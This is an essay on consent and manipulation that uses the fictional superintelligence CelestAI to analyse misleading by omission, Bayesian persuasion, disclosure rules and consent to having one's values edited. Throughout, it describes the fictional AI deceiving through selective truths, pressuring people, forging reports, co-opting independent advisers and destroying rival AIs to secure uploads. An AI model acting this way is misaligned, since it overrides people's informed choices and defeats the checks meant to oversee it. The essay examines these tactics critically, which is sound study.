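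When the persuader tells the truth selectively, it matters what the omitted fact was about. Nobody told Síofra that food would taste stronger in Equestria, but it is hard to believe that knowing this would have kept her in Berlin. CelestAI's failure to mention the pistol to Red Pearl is a harder case. The pistol had nothing to do with what uploading is like, so even a perfectly accurate leaflet about Equestria would have left it out. It mattered because Red Pearl might not have been dying in the first place if she had known about it.

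The accounts disagree more about Butterscotch than about the drink. If David didn't know that CelestAI was running her, he was in love with someone who was, in effect, the saleswoman. If he did know, the influence was open, and we have to decide whether his love was a mistake. It seems to have been a mistake until CelestAI gave Butterscotch a full mind of her own, and by then he had agreed.

Sarah Buss, a philosopher who doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, would be less troubled by this. She argued in 2005 that courtship involves a great deal of manipulation and that people are often glad of it. But a man who courts a woman usually wants her company, not her consent to something else. According to TV Tropes, when people question CelestAI's friendliness, she answers that it has a purpose but is no less real. She may be right, since a nurse can be paid to look after someone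 and also be fond of him. David could reasonably accept a companion whose friendliness has a purpose, but he would need to know about that purpose.

CelestAI can change someone's circumstances without influencing his beliefs or feelings directly. Joel Rudinow described a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. The man tricks the officer, but he only arranges the psychiatrist's circumstances so that she has to do what he wants. Some philosophers call both manipulation. Others, including Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word for certain ways of influencing someone's beliefs and feelings.

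Whether CelestAI had any right to make the change matters more for consent than what the change is called. The explosion and the untreated patient count heavily against her. Greg's cancelled missions are a harder case, because the help was hers to give or withdraw. But blackmailers often threaten only what they are entitled to do, such as reporting a crime to the police. Some philosophers in Wertheimer's tradition think blackmailers still act wrongly, because they tie a legitimate act to a demand it should not be tied to. CelestAI does something similar if she could have used Greg and dropped him only to get him to upload.

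CelestAI's patience looks like nagging, which most people call manipulation, but Noggle denies that someone manipulates you merely by offering rational arguments long after you have asked him to stop, though he agrees that it is excessive. Such persistence would be more serious if saying no used up a person's willpower. Michael Cholbi suggested in 2014 that manipulators can exploit this, citing experiments in which people who had just exercised self-control did worse on a second task. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated one such experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. But their participants worked for minutes, while CelestAI keeps going for decades. A better test is whether the person would still agree if she promised never to raise the subject again, because this would show whether she has changed his mind or he only wants her to stop.

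That leaves the tailored argument. If it is true and relevant, CelestAI neither pressures the listener nor gives him a false belief. But he may not know that she passed over dozens of other arguments because they would have failed, so some of her influence is hidden. Klenk and Gorin would object more strongly, because she chose this argument for its effect and would have chosen a bad one if it had worked better.

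She might reply that she has to begin somewhere, and that any beginning will favour one answer or the other. Noggle gives a good reason to reject this. Passengers on a packed underground train are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to make a rival for a job miss his interview by bumping him out of the door.

Still, a bad motive doesn't always invalidate consent. Suppose a doctor earns a commission on every prescription for a certain drug. She would recommend it to anyone, but one of her patients badly needs it. She accurately explains why, and he agrees to take it. She is a bad doctor, but he has consented to the drug. Klenk and Gorin may be right that CelestAI is manipulating people even when she argues well, but it doesn't follow that those people haven't consented.

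The patient can protect himself by asking a second doctor who earns no commission. When CelestAI gives David her dating statistics, he can ask only his friends for a second opinion, and some of them play *Equestria Online* too.

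## Does honesty protect the listener?

The obvious way to repair the consent rule is to add that CelestAI may say only true things. David could then trust what she told him about dating, and Lars could find out what was in his beer by asking.

### How honest CelestAI already is

CelestAI rarely tells an outright lie. According to TV Tropes, she avoids lying because people might stop trusting her, and she sometimes has to tell the truth, though the page doesn't list the occasions. Most of her honesty therefore seems to be strategic, and she would presumably lie when it was useful and nobody could find out. A man dying alone in an empty city can't check what she tells him or warn anyone else.

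Even when she has to be truthful, she can choose her words to mislead. For example, she claims to believe that her actions would not count as unethical by human moral standards, but she doesn't specify whose standards. Since someone has approved of almost everything, this commits her to very little. Her reply to Lars about coercion depends on wording in the same way.

In its 2025 research on honesty, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, defines an AI's lie as a statement that the AI believes is false. By this definition, CelestAI doesn't lie to Lars about coercion. She also doesn't lie to Red Pearl by sending her a photograph of Greg and leaving out his pistol, or to the public by letting terrorists blow up an old server farm, so a perfect lie detector would not go off in any of these cases.

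The philosopher Jennifer Saul doubts that misleading people is generally any better than lying to them. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), she describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. If the doctor says "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy", the answer isn't a lie, but it is hard to see why that should matter much.

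Hanna could have forbidden CelestAI to create false impressions by any means, including true statements and staged events. That would be a much better rule, but CelestAI could obey it completely and still leave her listeners no better off than if she had said nothing.

### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains how. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report the full outcome. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

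The judge acquits every defendant if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 percent if an investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60 percent by designing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

CelestAI could do the same with a test of whether uploading suits people. Suppose uploading would benefit 30 people in a hundred and harm the other 70, and each person will agree if their chance of benefiting is at least half. CelestAI designs a test with two results, "suits you" and "doesn't suit you", and publishes exactly how it works. All 30 people who would benefit get "suits you", and so do 30 of the other 70. Someone who gets this result has a 30 in 60 chance of benefiting, which is just enough, so all 60 agree. The remaining 40 learn for certain that uploading would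 harm them, and they refuse.

| What people learn | Upload and benefit | Upload and suffer | Rightly stay | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| The result of CelestAI's test | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

CelestAI's test produces 70 right decisions, the same number as no test at all. It helps 30 people to a better life and leads 30 others into a worse one. On average her listeners gain nothing, although nobody lied to them and they all reasoned correctly. (If people refused at exactly even odds, she could give "suits you" to 29 of the 70 instead of 30, and her listeners would gain very slightly.)

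The test works because the persuader makes no one more confident than they need to be to agree. A person with a 90 percent chance of benefiting agrees no more firmly than one with a 50 percent chance, so confidence above 50 percent doesn't help her. She gives good news to as many people as she can without letting their confidence fall below 50 percent, and concentrates the bad news on people who were going to refuse anyway.

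Correct reasoning does limit how often she can persuade people. A person's estimate may rise or fall after a test, but the average of the possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the estimate he began with. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If more than 60 percent of people reached an estimate of 0.5, the average would be above 0.3, so no truthful test can persuade more than 60 percent. However many truthful tests she runs, someone who starts at 0.3 and interprets every result correctly has at most a 60 percent chance of ever reaching 0.5.

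Honesty therefore gives some protection to people who reason well. CelestAI gets a yes from 43 percent of the people whom uploading would harm, far below the 98 percent used in the argument that a guaranteed yes is no evidence. To get close to 98 percent of them, she would have to exploit mistakes in their reasoning, or change their circumstances or what they want.

Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss free trials as one application, and the Equestria Experience centres offer something similar. An hour in virtual reality is a sort of test of whether a visitor would be happy in Equestria, and CelestAI decides what happens in it. Without faking anything, she could arrange an hour that delights everyone who would be happy there and many people who wouldn't be.

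Unlike the prosecutor, CelestAI wants her listeners to be satisfied afterwards. This may not make her more forthcoming, since Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a speaker whose preferences are closer to the listener's sometimes reveals less.

### Listeners who are harder to please

Uploading is permanent, so a sensible person might want better than even odds of benefiting. Matthew Robertson adapted the prosecutor example to a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than letting a guilty one go. Suppose a woman scores a right decision as 1, declining an upload that would have benefited her as 0, and accepting one that harms her as minus 2. She should then agree only if her chance of benefiting is at least three-quarters.

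If everyone is like her, CelestAI can give the result "suits you" to only 10 of the 70 people whom uploading would harm, and 40 people agree to upload instead of 60. Fewer people are harmed, but by their own scoring the group still gains nothing. The 40 who upload score 30 − 20 = 10 points in total and the 60 who stay score 60. That makes 70, the same as if everyone had stayed at home without taking a test.

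Robertson points out that the prosecutor needs to know precisely how cautious the judge is, so people could benefit by keeping their caution secret. If CelestAI designs her test for people who need a three-quarters chance, but they would settle for half, 40 of the hundred upload, only 10 of those suffer, and 90 of the hundred decide correctly. CelestAI does sometimes misjudge people, as when she underestimated how much Greg valued bluntness, but someone who has played her game every evening for a year can hide little about their caution from her.

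*Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops a different assumption, that the prosecutor knows what share of defendants are guilty. In its model, the judge has the advantage because she has seen many cases and the prosecutor is inexperienced. In upload fiction, the persuader has the advantage, because CelestAI has watched millions of people make a decision that each listener will face only once. If listeners start by overestimating how many people uploading suits, perhaps because they hear mostly from happy emigrants, many of them may agree without any test.

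### Assuming the worst about silence

Two economists had given listeners a more hopeful answer thirty years earlier. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows how good his product is and can prove it. He may withhold information but can't lie. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst about anything he leaves out, and that he will therefore disclose almost everything.

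Suppose CelestAI can prove to each person how well uploading would suit them on a scale from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. At first she tells only the 4s and 5s their scores. People who hear nothing can work out that they score 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so she does better by telling the 3s their score too. Then those who hear nothing must be 1s or 2s, which gives her a reason to tell the 2s as well. Only the 1s are left hearing nothing, and they can infer their score from that.

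The same reasoning would defeat CelestAI's two-result test if she already knew whom uploading would suit. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty when he plans the investigation, so the judge can't infer anything about guilt from his choice of a vague one. But if CelestAI could prove the answer for each person, the 60 people who got "suits you" should ask why she gave them only even odds that it was true. If they all refused to upload without proof, she would have to give it to the 30 who would benefit. The other 30 would stay, and all one hundred people would decide correctly.

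People aren't usually this suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin report an experiment in which volunteers played almost exactly this game for money, with secret numbers from 1 to 5. Players who knew the numbers often kept quiet about low ones, and players who had to guess them guessed too high when told nothing.

A listener also has to know that the speaker has information to withhold. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that silence is ambiguous if the speaker may simply have no information. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 percent chance that uploading has a serious drawback for him. If he is sure that CelestAI has checked and would have told him good news, he can conclude from her silence that the drawback exists. If he thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she has checked,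 her silence raises his estimate from 20 percent to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22 percent. CelestAI has almost always checked, but the old server farm made her seem less capable than she is, so listeners are less suspicious of her silence.

The greatest difficulty is that CelestAI knows so much more than her listeners. Someone buying a used car knows to check mileage, rust and past accidents, and can be suspicious if the dealer skips one. Nobody has such a list for Equestria, and hardly anyone considering uploading would have asked what CelestAI planned to do with the inhabitants of other galaxies.

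The LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion* is by an economist who was reminded of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model while reading about the dangers of persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion there is that defining all the possible states of the world would usually be impossible in practice. Unless listeners can list those states, they can't work out which ones CelestAI is avoiding.

A listener who assumed the worst about everything CelestAI hasn't mentioned would refuse every offer, including good ones, because anyone who speaks leaves out nearly everything they know. CelestAI may also have an innocent reason for leaving something out. In Chatoyance's story, CelestAI turns Síofra's body into compost, which has no effect on life as a pony but might well put someone off becoming one.

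### A duty to tell everything that matters

A designer might make CelestAI volunteer information, since listeners can't ask about what they haven't thought of. Medical law imposes a similar duty on doctors. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk because she believed most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should realise this particular patient would think significant.

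Under a similar rule, CelestAI would have to tell David who was running Butterscotch, and tell everyone that the pony who wakes up might be only a copy of them. She would also have to use the most revealing test she had. In the example above, that would raise the number of right decisions from 70 to 100.

But CelestAI would judge what each person thinks significant, and she would still choose the order, emphasis and timing of what she disclosed. If the rule instead made her disclose everything, she could bury the important facts in millions of pages of unimportant ones.

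Making her admit that she wants people to upload would probably do little to protect them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

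### Somebody else to ask

An independent adviser could help people find the facts that matter, but only if the adviser chooses what to investigate. Suppose CelestAI designs the test and an outside institute runs it and reports the results, but her influence there lets her write one report in five herself. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar arrangement, in which a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether a political leader dictated it.

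CelestAI would write "suits you" in every report she forged. To keep that result believable, she would make the real test stricter, so that it passed only two-sevenths of the people it tested who would be harmed by uploading. Of the 70 people who would be harmed, 14 would get a forged report and 16 of the other 56 would pass the real test. That again makes 30, so 60 people still agree at even odds and her listeners still gain nothing. She could do this until she was forging three reports in seven. Beyond that, everyone who understood the arrangement would refuse.

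If the institute chose the most revealing test instead, and she still forged one report in five, 44 people would agree and 30 of them would benefit. Another 56 would rightly stay, so 86 people would make the right decision.

The institute would have trouble finding such a test, though. Equestria runs on CelestAI's hardware, so she could choose which ponies the institute's investigators met, and she could also talk to the investigators herself. A rule against misleading a person deciding whether to upload doesn't protect him if she may mislead or recruit his adviser.

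### An equally capable opponent

A second superintelligence that wanted people to stay on Earth could find out things that human investigators couldn't. Suppose it too may run only truthful tests. CelestAI has given "suits you" to 60 people, 30 of whom would benefit. The opponent picks one of those 30 and proves to him that uploading would suit him. The other 59 now have a 29 in 59 chance of benefiting, slightly less than half, so they all refuse. CelestAI then picks one of the 30 people whom uploading would harm and proves to him that he should stay. The remaining 58 have even odds, so they agree again. Each side can keep reversing the result until no one is in doubt, and then the 30 people who would benefit choose to upload.

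Gentzkow and Kamenica similarly found in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that speakers with directly opposed interests generally reveal everything. Milgrom and John Roberts had shown in 1986 that competition between interested parties can protect even listeners who aren't suspicious enough, because each side points out what the other leaves out. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed applying the same idea to real AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge.

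An opponent would protect the listener more than any of the other safeguards, but it has to be as capable as CelestAI and stay opposed to her. If it is weaker, it will miss some of what she leaves out. If both would gain from a deal, they might agree to divide humanity and stop correcting each other. The listener must also be able to tell a proof from something that looks like one. Otherwise he will have two superintelligences trying to persuade him instead of one, and he will side with the more persuasive.

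Such an opponent would not last long in Iceman's story, because CelestAI destroys a rival AI when she finds one and persuades the programmers who could build another to emigrate.

Even a perfect opponent could only tell people the truth about the choice in front of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker can't change what each option is worth to the listener, but CelestAI can. Once enough people have left, an honest opponent would have to admit that Lars is better off uploading. If he says he could never enjoy being a pony, CelestAI can truthfully reply that she could change that too, as soon as he agrees.

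## Can anyone agree in advance to have their mind changed?

If Lars accepts that offer, a pony with different tastes will judge whether he chose rightly. The problem would remain even with the fairest persuader. Suppose that anyone thinking of uploading talks not to CelestAI but to a nurse who doesn't mind what they decide, answers every question truthfully and gives them a year to think it over. Doctors have a standard for consent in such conditions, so we can ask whether an uploader could meet it.

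### What the nurse can explain

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, competence and voluntariness.

Most adults could pass the competence test. In *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988), Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso ask whether a patient can state a choice, understand the facts, appreciate that they apply to her, and reason about her options. Rachel might manage all of this, but she is a child, and a hospital would want more than her consent. The nurse also ensures that consent is voluntary, at least while people still have a working world to go home to.

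Disclosure is harder because CelestAI changes people's minds during the upload. In Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, Lavender is surprised that she can already walk. CelestAI explains that Lavender wouldn't have valued learning from scratch, so "I took care of all such issues before I awakened you". CelestAI is guessing what Síofra would have agreed to. The guess is probably right, but doctors aren't normally allowed to rely on guesses like this. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that he had committed battery, however skilful the operation was.

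The nurse could solve this by reading out every planned change and asking for a separate yes to each. Some of the changes deserve careful thought. Within minutes of waking, Lavender notices that a stallion's scent makes her heart beat faster, "though she knew not why", and by bedtime he has kissed her. Síofra might have been delighted at the prospect, but people like to be told about this kind of thing in advance.

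The remaining requirement for consent is understanding. Even after the nurse describes the machine, the edits and the castle in Canterlot, the patient may not understand whether she will survive or what life as a pony will be worth to her.

### Who wakes up

Readers of the story have argued for years about whether the pony is the same person who sat in the chair. Alistair Young dismisses the doubters' comments as "wibbling". The nurse only needs to know whether someone can consent while the question is unsettled.

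Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a machine much like CelestAI's. It records a man's body and brain on Earth, destroys them, and builds an exact replica on Mars. A newer model leaves the original man alive and able to talk to his replica, but it damages his heart and he will die within days. Parfit thought people who ask whether the replica is "really" the same man are looking for a further fact that doesn't exist. In his view, what matters is that somebody will have the man's memories, character and intentions, and this is about as good as ordinary survival.

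If Parfit is right, the nurse can tell her patient everything there is to know; otherwise, there is a fact that matters enormously and that nobody can discover. Lavender checks her memories and feelings and concludes that she is still Síofra. But if CelestAI had made two ponies from one recording, both would have passed that check, although they couldn't both be Síofra.

Someone who knows about the doubt can still accept the risk, as the first volunteers for a new drug do. But drug trials eventually produce answers, whereas the nurse could learn nothing about survival from a million contented ponies, since copies would be contented too. So her patient would also have to accept that no one will ever find out.

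Whether the patient survives the change also affects what she is agreeing to. If Lavender is Síofra, Síofra agreed to changes in her own mind. If Lavender is somebody new, Síofra agreed to die, and CelestAI then designed a person with a taste for stallions, much as she designed Butterscotch. Síofra's permission can't cover designing Lavender, because people can waive only their own rights. Nobody could have asked Lavender before she existed, so CelestAI would need some justification for the design other than consent.

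On Parfit's view, there is no sharp line between these possibilities, because psychological connections come in degrees. A woman who agrees to have her sense of smell repaired is clearly deciding about her own future, but if she agrees to new loves, new fears and a new sense of humour, she is deciding for someone more like an heir.

### Experiences nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made in the usual way, even when survival isn't in doubt. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, such as what durian tastes like. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Having a child is often transformative in both ways.

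People normally decide by imagining what each outcome would be like for them, judging how good it would be, and allowing for how likely it is. Paul argues that this fails for transformative experiences because you can't imagine the outcome well enough to give it a value. If the experience will also change your values, you have to choose whether to judge it by your current values or your future ones. Her example is very close to Lars's position, with vampires instead of ponies. Your friends have all become vampires, and they tell you that it is marvellous but that you can't understand it until you try it. Once you become a vampire, you can't go back.

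Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that you can estimate the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Someone who has never tasted durian can find out how many people like it, and how many of those also like strong cheese. Elizabeth Barnes replied differently the same year, arguing that a woman who doesn't want to become the sort of person who is glad to have children can reasonably refuse motherhood for that reason, even if she accepts that it would make her glad.

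These replies seem good enough for consent, which demands less than Paul's ideal of rational choice. Nobody thinks first-time parents failed to consent to parenthood because they couldn't imagine it. A patient needs to understand that she can't picture the result and that it may change what she wants, and the nurse can explain both in an afternoon.

The conflict between earlier and later values is harder to deal with, and CelestAI makes it much worse. Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we take a weighted average of what our different selves value. Suppose a woman rates her life on Earth at 60 and life as a pony at 20, but would rate pony life at 95 once she had lived it. If her present values get weight w and her later values get the rest, uploading is worth

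20w + 95(1 − w).

This exceeds 60 only if w is below about 0.47, so a woman who gives both selves equal weight should stay at home. If CelestAI offers to alter her so that she rates pony life at 1,000, she should upload unless her present values get about 96 percent of the weight. Capping the ratings at 100 would help, but CelestAI would raise everyone's rating to the cap. Parents' values also change when they have a child, but nobody designs the new values to make the decision look good.

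### Psychedelic therapy

Doctors already face a mild version of this problem. Psychiatrists have been testing psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, on people with depression, addiction or a fear of dying. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave a high dose to 36 healthy volunteers, and about two-thirds of them ranked the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. In 2011 Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Griffiths reported that more than a year after taking the drug, volunteers who had a mystical experience on it still scored higher than before on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Patients therefore have to agree to an experience that those who have had it say they can't describe, and that may change their personality.

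William Smith and Dominic Sisti argue in *Ethics and Ego Dissolution* (2021) that doctors should get fuller consent for psilocybin than for other psychiatric drugs. They want doctors to warn patients about possible changes in personality and outlook as well as the usual side effects. Fuller disclosure wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks patients can't understand the warning.

Daniel Villiger answers that worry in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024). He argues that patients often know enough to consent, because they know they want to escape their present state and that the therapy is an effective way to do it. They don't have to foresee what the experience will be like. His argument applies well to dying people, and perhaps to Síofra, who hated her job and her colleagues. It is much weaker for someone who likes his life and is merely curious about Equestria.

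But even a desperate patient doesn't consent to everything that would end the despair. If a pill cured depression by making people indifferent to their children, a patient who said "I want to stop feeling like this" wouldn't have consented to it. Villiger's argument works best when the treatment changes little besides what the patient wants to be rid of. Psilocybin sometimes changes more than that, but no therapist can use it to give a patient a particular set of values. Patients can also still say afterward that the session was horrible, and some do.

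### Lars asks to be changed

CelestAI can install values, but she does so for Lars only when he asks. Until then, she doesn't change his opinion that Equestria is too girly, and he is miserable for his first month there as Hoppy Times.

By the end of the month, he wants the edit he would have refused at first, and he complains that she didn't arrange things so that he would want it. "This month has been terrible!" he tells her in the exchange TV Tropes quotes. He swears when he realizes that the terrible month was how she got him to want the edit.

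Lars's complaint is strange. He thinks CelestAI should have steered him, and he is cross because he believes she forgot to. A defender of CelestAI could fairly say that Lars approved of the method before he knew she had used it, but by then she had been using it on him for a month.

In some ways this is a better agreement than the drunken one that brought him to Equestria. Nothing suggests he is drunk this time, and he knows what the edit will do. He has also spent a month as a pony who doesn't enjoy being one, so he understands the alternative from experience, which nobody can do before uploading.

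But his alternatives are dreadful, and CelestAI controls all of them. He has no body to go back to, so he can go on hating his life, accept the edit, or ask to die. She allows death only if she is convinced that it would satisfy his values. She also runs the world that is making him miserable, and we don't know whether she made the month worse or only let it happen.

Asking for different feelings isn't always suspect. People with depression ask their doctors for help feeling different, and a smoker may ask for a drug that dulls his craving because he wishes he didn't have it. Lars likewise wishes he didn't hate being a pony. But his case looks much less like theirs because the persuader who would change his feelings also caused his complaint.

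Afterwards he is happy. He spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex in a private world with nearly a hundred mares for every stallion.

### One small change at a time

In Skyros's story, a pony named Crystal Seed asks for changes that she wants for her own reasons. Pony minds, like human ones, can normally hold about seven things in working memory. CelestAI raises Crystal's limit to about seventy so that she can study the mathematics underlying Equestria. Crystal would like still more, but CelestAI, who could give her whatever she asks for, sensibly warns her that with too large a memory she might start to prefer theories that are too complicated.

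Crystal soon talks almost entirely to minds like her own. Her friend Mistral, the former AI researcher Ryan, comes to say goodbye and can only half understand her. He could stay friends with her by making the same changes, but he doesn't want to. Crystal doesn't seem to regret anything. But each time she agrees to a further change, she is already the pony that the last change produced.

Scott Alexander's *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012) shows how agreeing to have your mind changed can go wrong even when each agreement is sensible. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. He takes it, since he will still be almost entirely peaceful and can give the money to charity. Perhaps he would be willing to take five such pills. But after five pills he is only 95 percent as opposed to murder as he was at the start, so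 he minds the sixth less than he would have then. He could give informed consent to every pill and still end up a murderer.

She would do better to ask Gandhi at the start how far he was willing to go, and then hold him to that limit. That means sometimes refusing a later Gandhi who is lucid and sincerely wants another pill.

### Being glad afterwards

CelestAI could point out that almost nobody complains afterwards. Lavender is ashamed of having doubted her, and the edited Lars is enjoying himself.

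Gratitude can't create permission after the fact. If a neighbour takes your car at noon without asking, and you tell him in the evening that you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he still had no permission at noon. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined a psychological process that could convert two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs to each other's view. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs in time, but Rawls thought we still may not put them through the process against their will.

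Someone's later approval can be evidence that a change was good for them only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. If CelestAI had made Lars love sorting gravel by colour, alone, for ever, and had built thanks into the edit, he would have thanked her for that too. His approval would be the same whatever she did to him, so it isn't evidence that she did him good.

Women who have had a sterilisation operation make a useful comparison, because the surgery doesn't alter their opinions. Susan Hillis and colleagues followed more than 11,000 of them and reported in 1999 that, within fourteen years, about 20 percent of those sterilised at thirty or younger had expressed regret, against 6 percent of the older ones. Because a good many women said they regretted the operation, the others' saying they were satisfied was some evidence that they were.

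People can also come to approve of a decision without anyone editing them. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) discusses a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she is older. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she didn't wait. Harman argues that the girl can be right to be glad later and still have made a bad decision. She will be glad because she is attached to a particular child, but that child doesn't exist yet and gives her no reason to have it. Lavender may similarly be glad that she uploaded because she loves the stallion who kissed her. Her love would be a reason to stay in Equestria, but it was not a reason for Síofra to go.

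### Asking the earlier self

The later self's approval is so easy to produce that perhaps the earlier self should decide. Peter Railton suggested in *Moral Realism* (1986) that what is good for someone depends on what he would want for himself if he had full information and reasoned perfectly. On this view, Lars benefits from the edit if the old Lars would have wanted it, knowing exactly how it would turn out.

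The old Lars refused, or would have, but he didn't have full information. He would have needed to know what it is like to love being a pony, and it is doubtful that he could learn that and still be the old Lars. Connie Rosati made a similar objection to full-information theories in 1995. She argued that a person who took in what all the possible lives were like from the inside might change so much that there would be little reason to trust her as a judge for the person she used to be. In Equestria, Lars would also be getting the information from CelestAI, which wants his consent.

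Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who tries to bind his older self to his present ideals. He will inherit large estates in a few years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

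Lars could have made a similar arrangement before he uploaded, by giving a friend the right to forbid any edit to his tastes. The friend would probably have uploaded by then too. Even if the friend objected, the arrangement would have had no effect in Iceman's story, because the consent rule requires only that Lars agree at the time of the edit.

It isn't obvious that a young man's ideals should always override those of his older self. If the nobleman had been a bigot at twenty and had made his wife promise to keep his children from marrying foreigners, most people would want her to break the promise. An earlier self's one advantage over a later one in CelestAI's world is that CelestAI hadn't yet edited it, but it may still have been ignorant or wrong.

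Doctors meet the same conflict in advance directives, which state how people want to be treated if they can no longer decide. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Dworkin would follow the document, because the earlier Margo was able to judge what made her life as a whole a good one. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors would be letting a contented woman die for the sake of concerns she no longer has.

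In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on a request she had written before her illness became severe. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and when she tried to get up during the procedure, her family held her down. In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a written request when a patient can no longer express her wishes.

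Dworkin's argument supports the earlier Lars less than it seems to. Directives take effect when people lose the ability to decide, but the edited Lars, a pony who loves being a pony, can reason as well as he ever did. If a competent patient revokes her directive, her doctors have to accept it. Under medical practice, then, the edited Lars would get to decide, for much the same reason that nobody would have been allowed to edit him without his consent.

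### Approval that could count

Later approval is still fairly good evidence when the change left alone whatever the person uses to judge it. Síofra liked eating before she uploaded, so when Chatoyance has Lavender delight in lunch, a repaired sense of smell is giving her more of something she already valued. Her approval would be weaker evidence if CelestAI had edited her to love hay. Lavender also finds that having CelestAI read her mind all the time doesn't seem "the least bit threatening", and even she thinks this is odd. Síofra had taken a long time to decide whether to trust CelestAI at all. Perhaps a pleasant day changed her mind, or perhaps something else did, and we can't tell which from her approval.

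People could also say beforehand what would count as success. A man might write that the edit worked if, a year later, he still talks to his brother every week and still finishes the books he starts. His friends could check this without asking whether he is pleased. He would have to hide the list from CelestAI, or she would aim to satisfy it.

A better test is to undo the change and ask again. Dutch doctors did something like this with a 62-year-old man whose case Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in 2004. Current from an electrode in his brain relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. The doctors switched it off, which left him bedridden but able to think clearly, and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His answer carries weight because the current wasn't affecting his mind when he gave it.

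CelestAI could presumably do the same for Lars by giving him back his old tastes for a day while letting him keep his memories of enjoying himself. Suppose the edit was as likely to be bad for him as good, and that the restored Lars would approve of 90 percent of good edits and 30 percent of bad ones. If he approves, the chance that this edit was good rises from 50 to 75 percent. The edited Lars would approve of every edit, good or bad, so his approval would leave the chance at 50 percent. The restored Lars might judge the edit unfairly, but he could reject it. CelestAI would have to promise that the day wouldn't be another terrible one.

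The test requires someone who remembers both lives. In Skyros's story, Mistral no longer enjoys looking back on his human past, so he considers asking CelestAI to erase it and give him a pony's childhood instead. He decides this is probably unnecessary, which leaves him able to compare the two lives.

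## How persuasive AI systems have been measured to be

Most doubts about consent in Iceman's story depend on a persuader who almost never fails, largely because she tailors her approach to each listener. For years the nearest thing to evidence about such a persuader was the AI-box role-play, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Researchers can now test real AI systems on thousands of people. They mostly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

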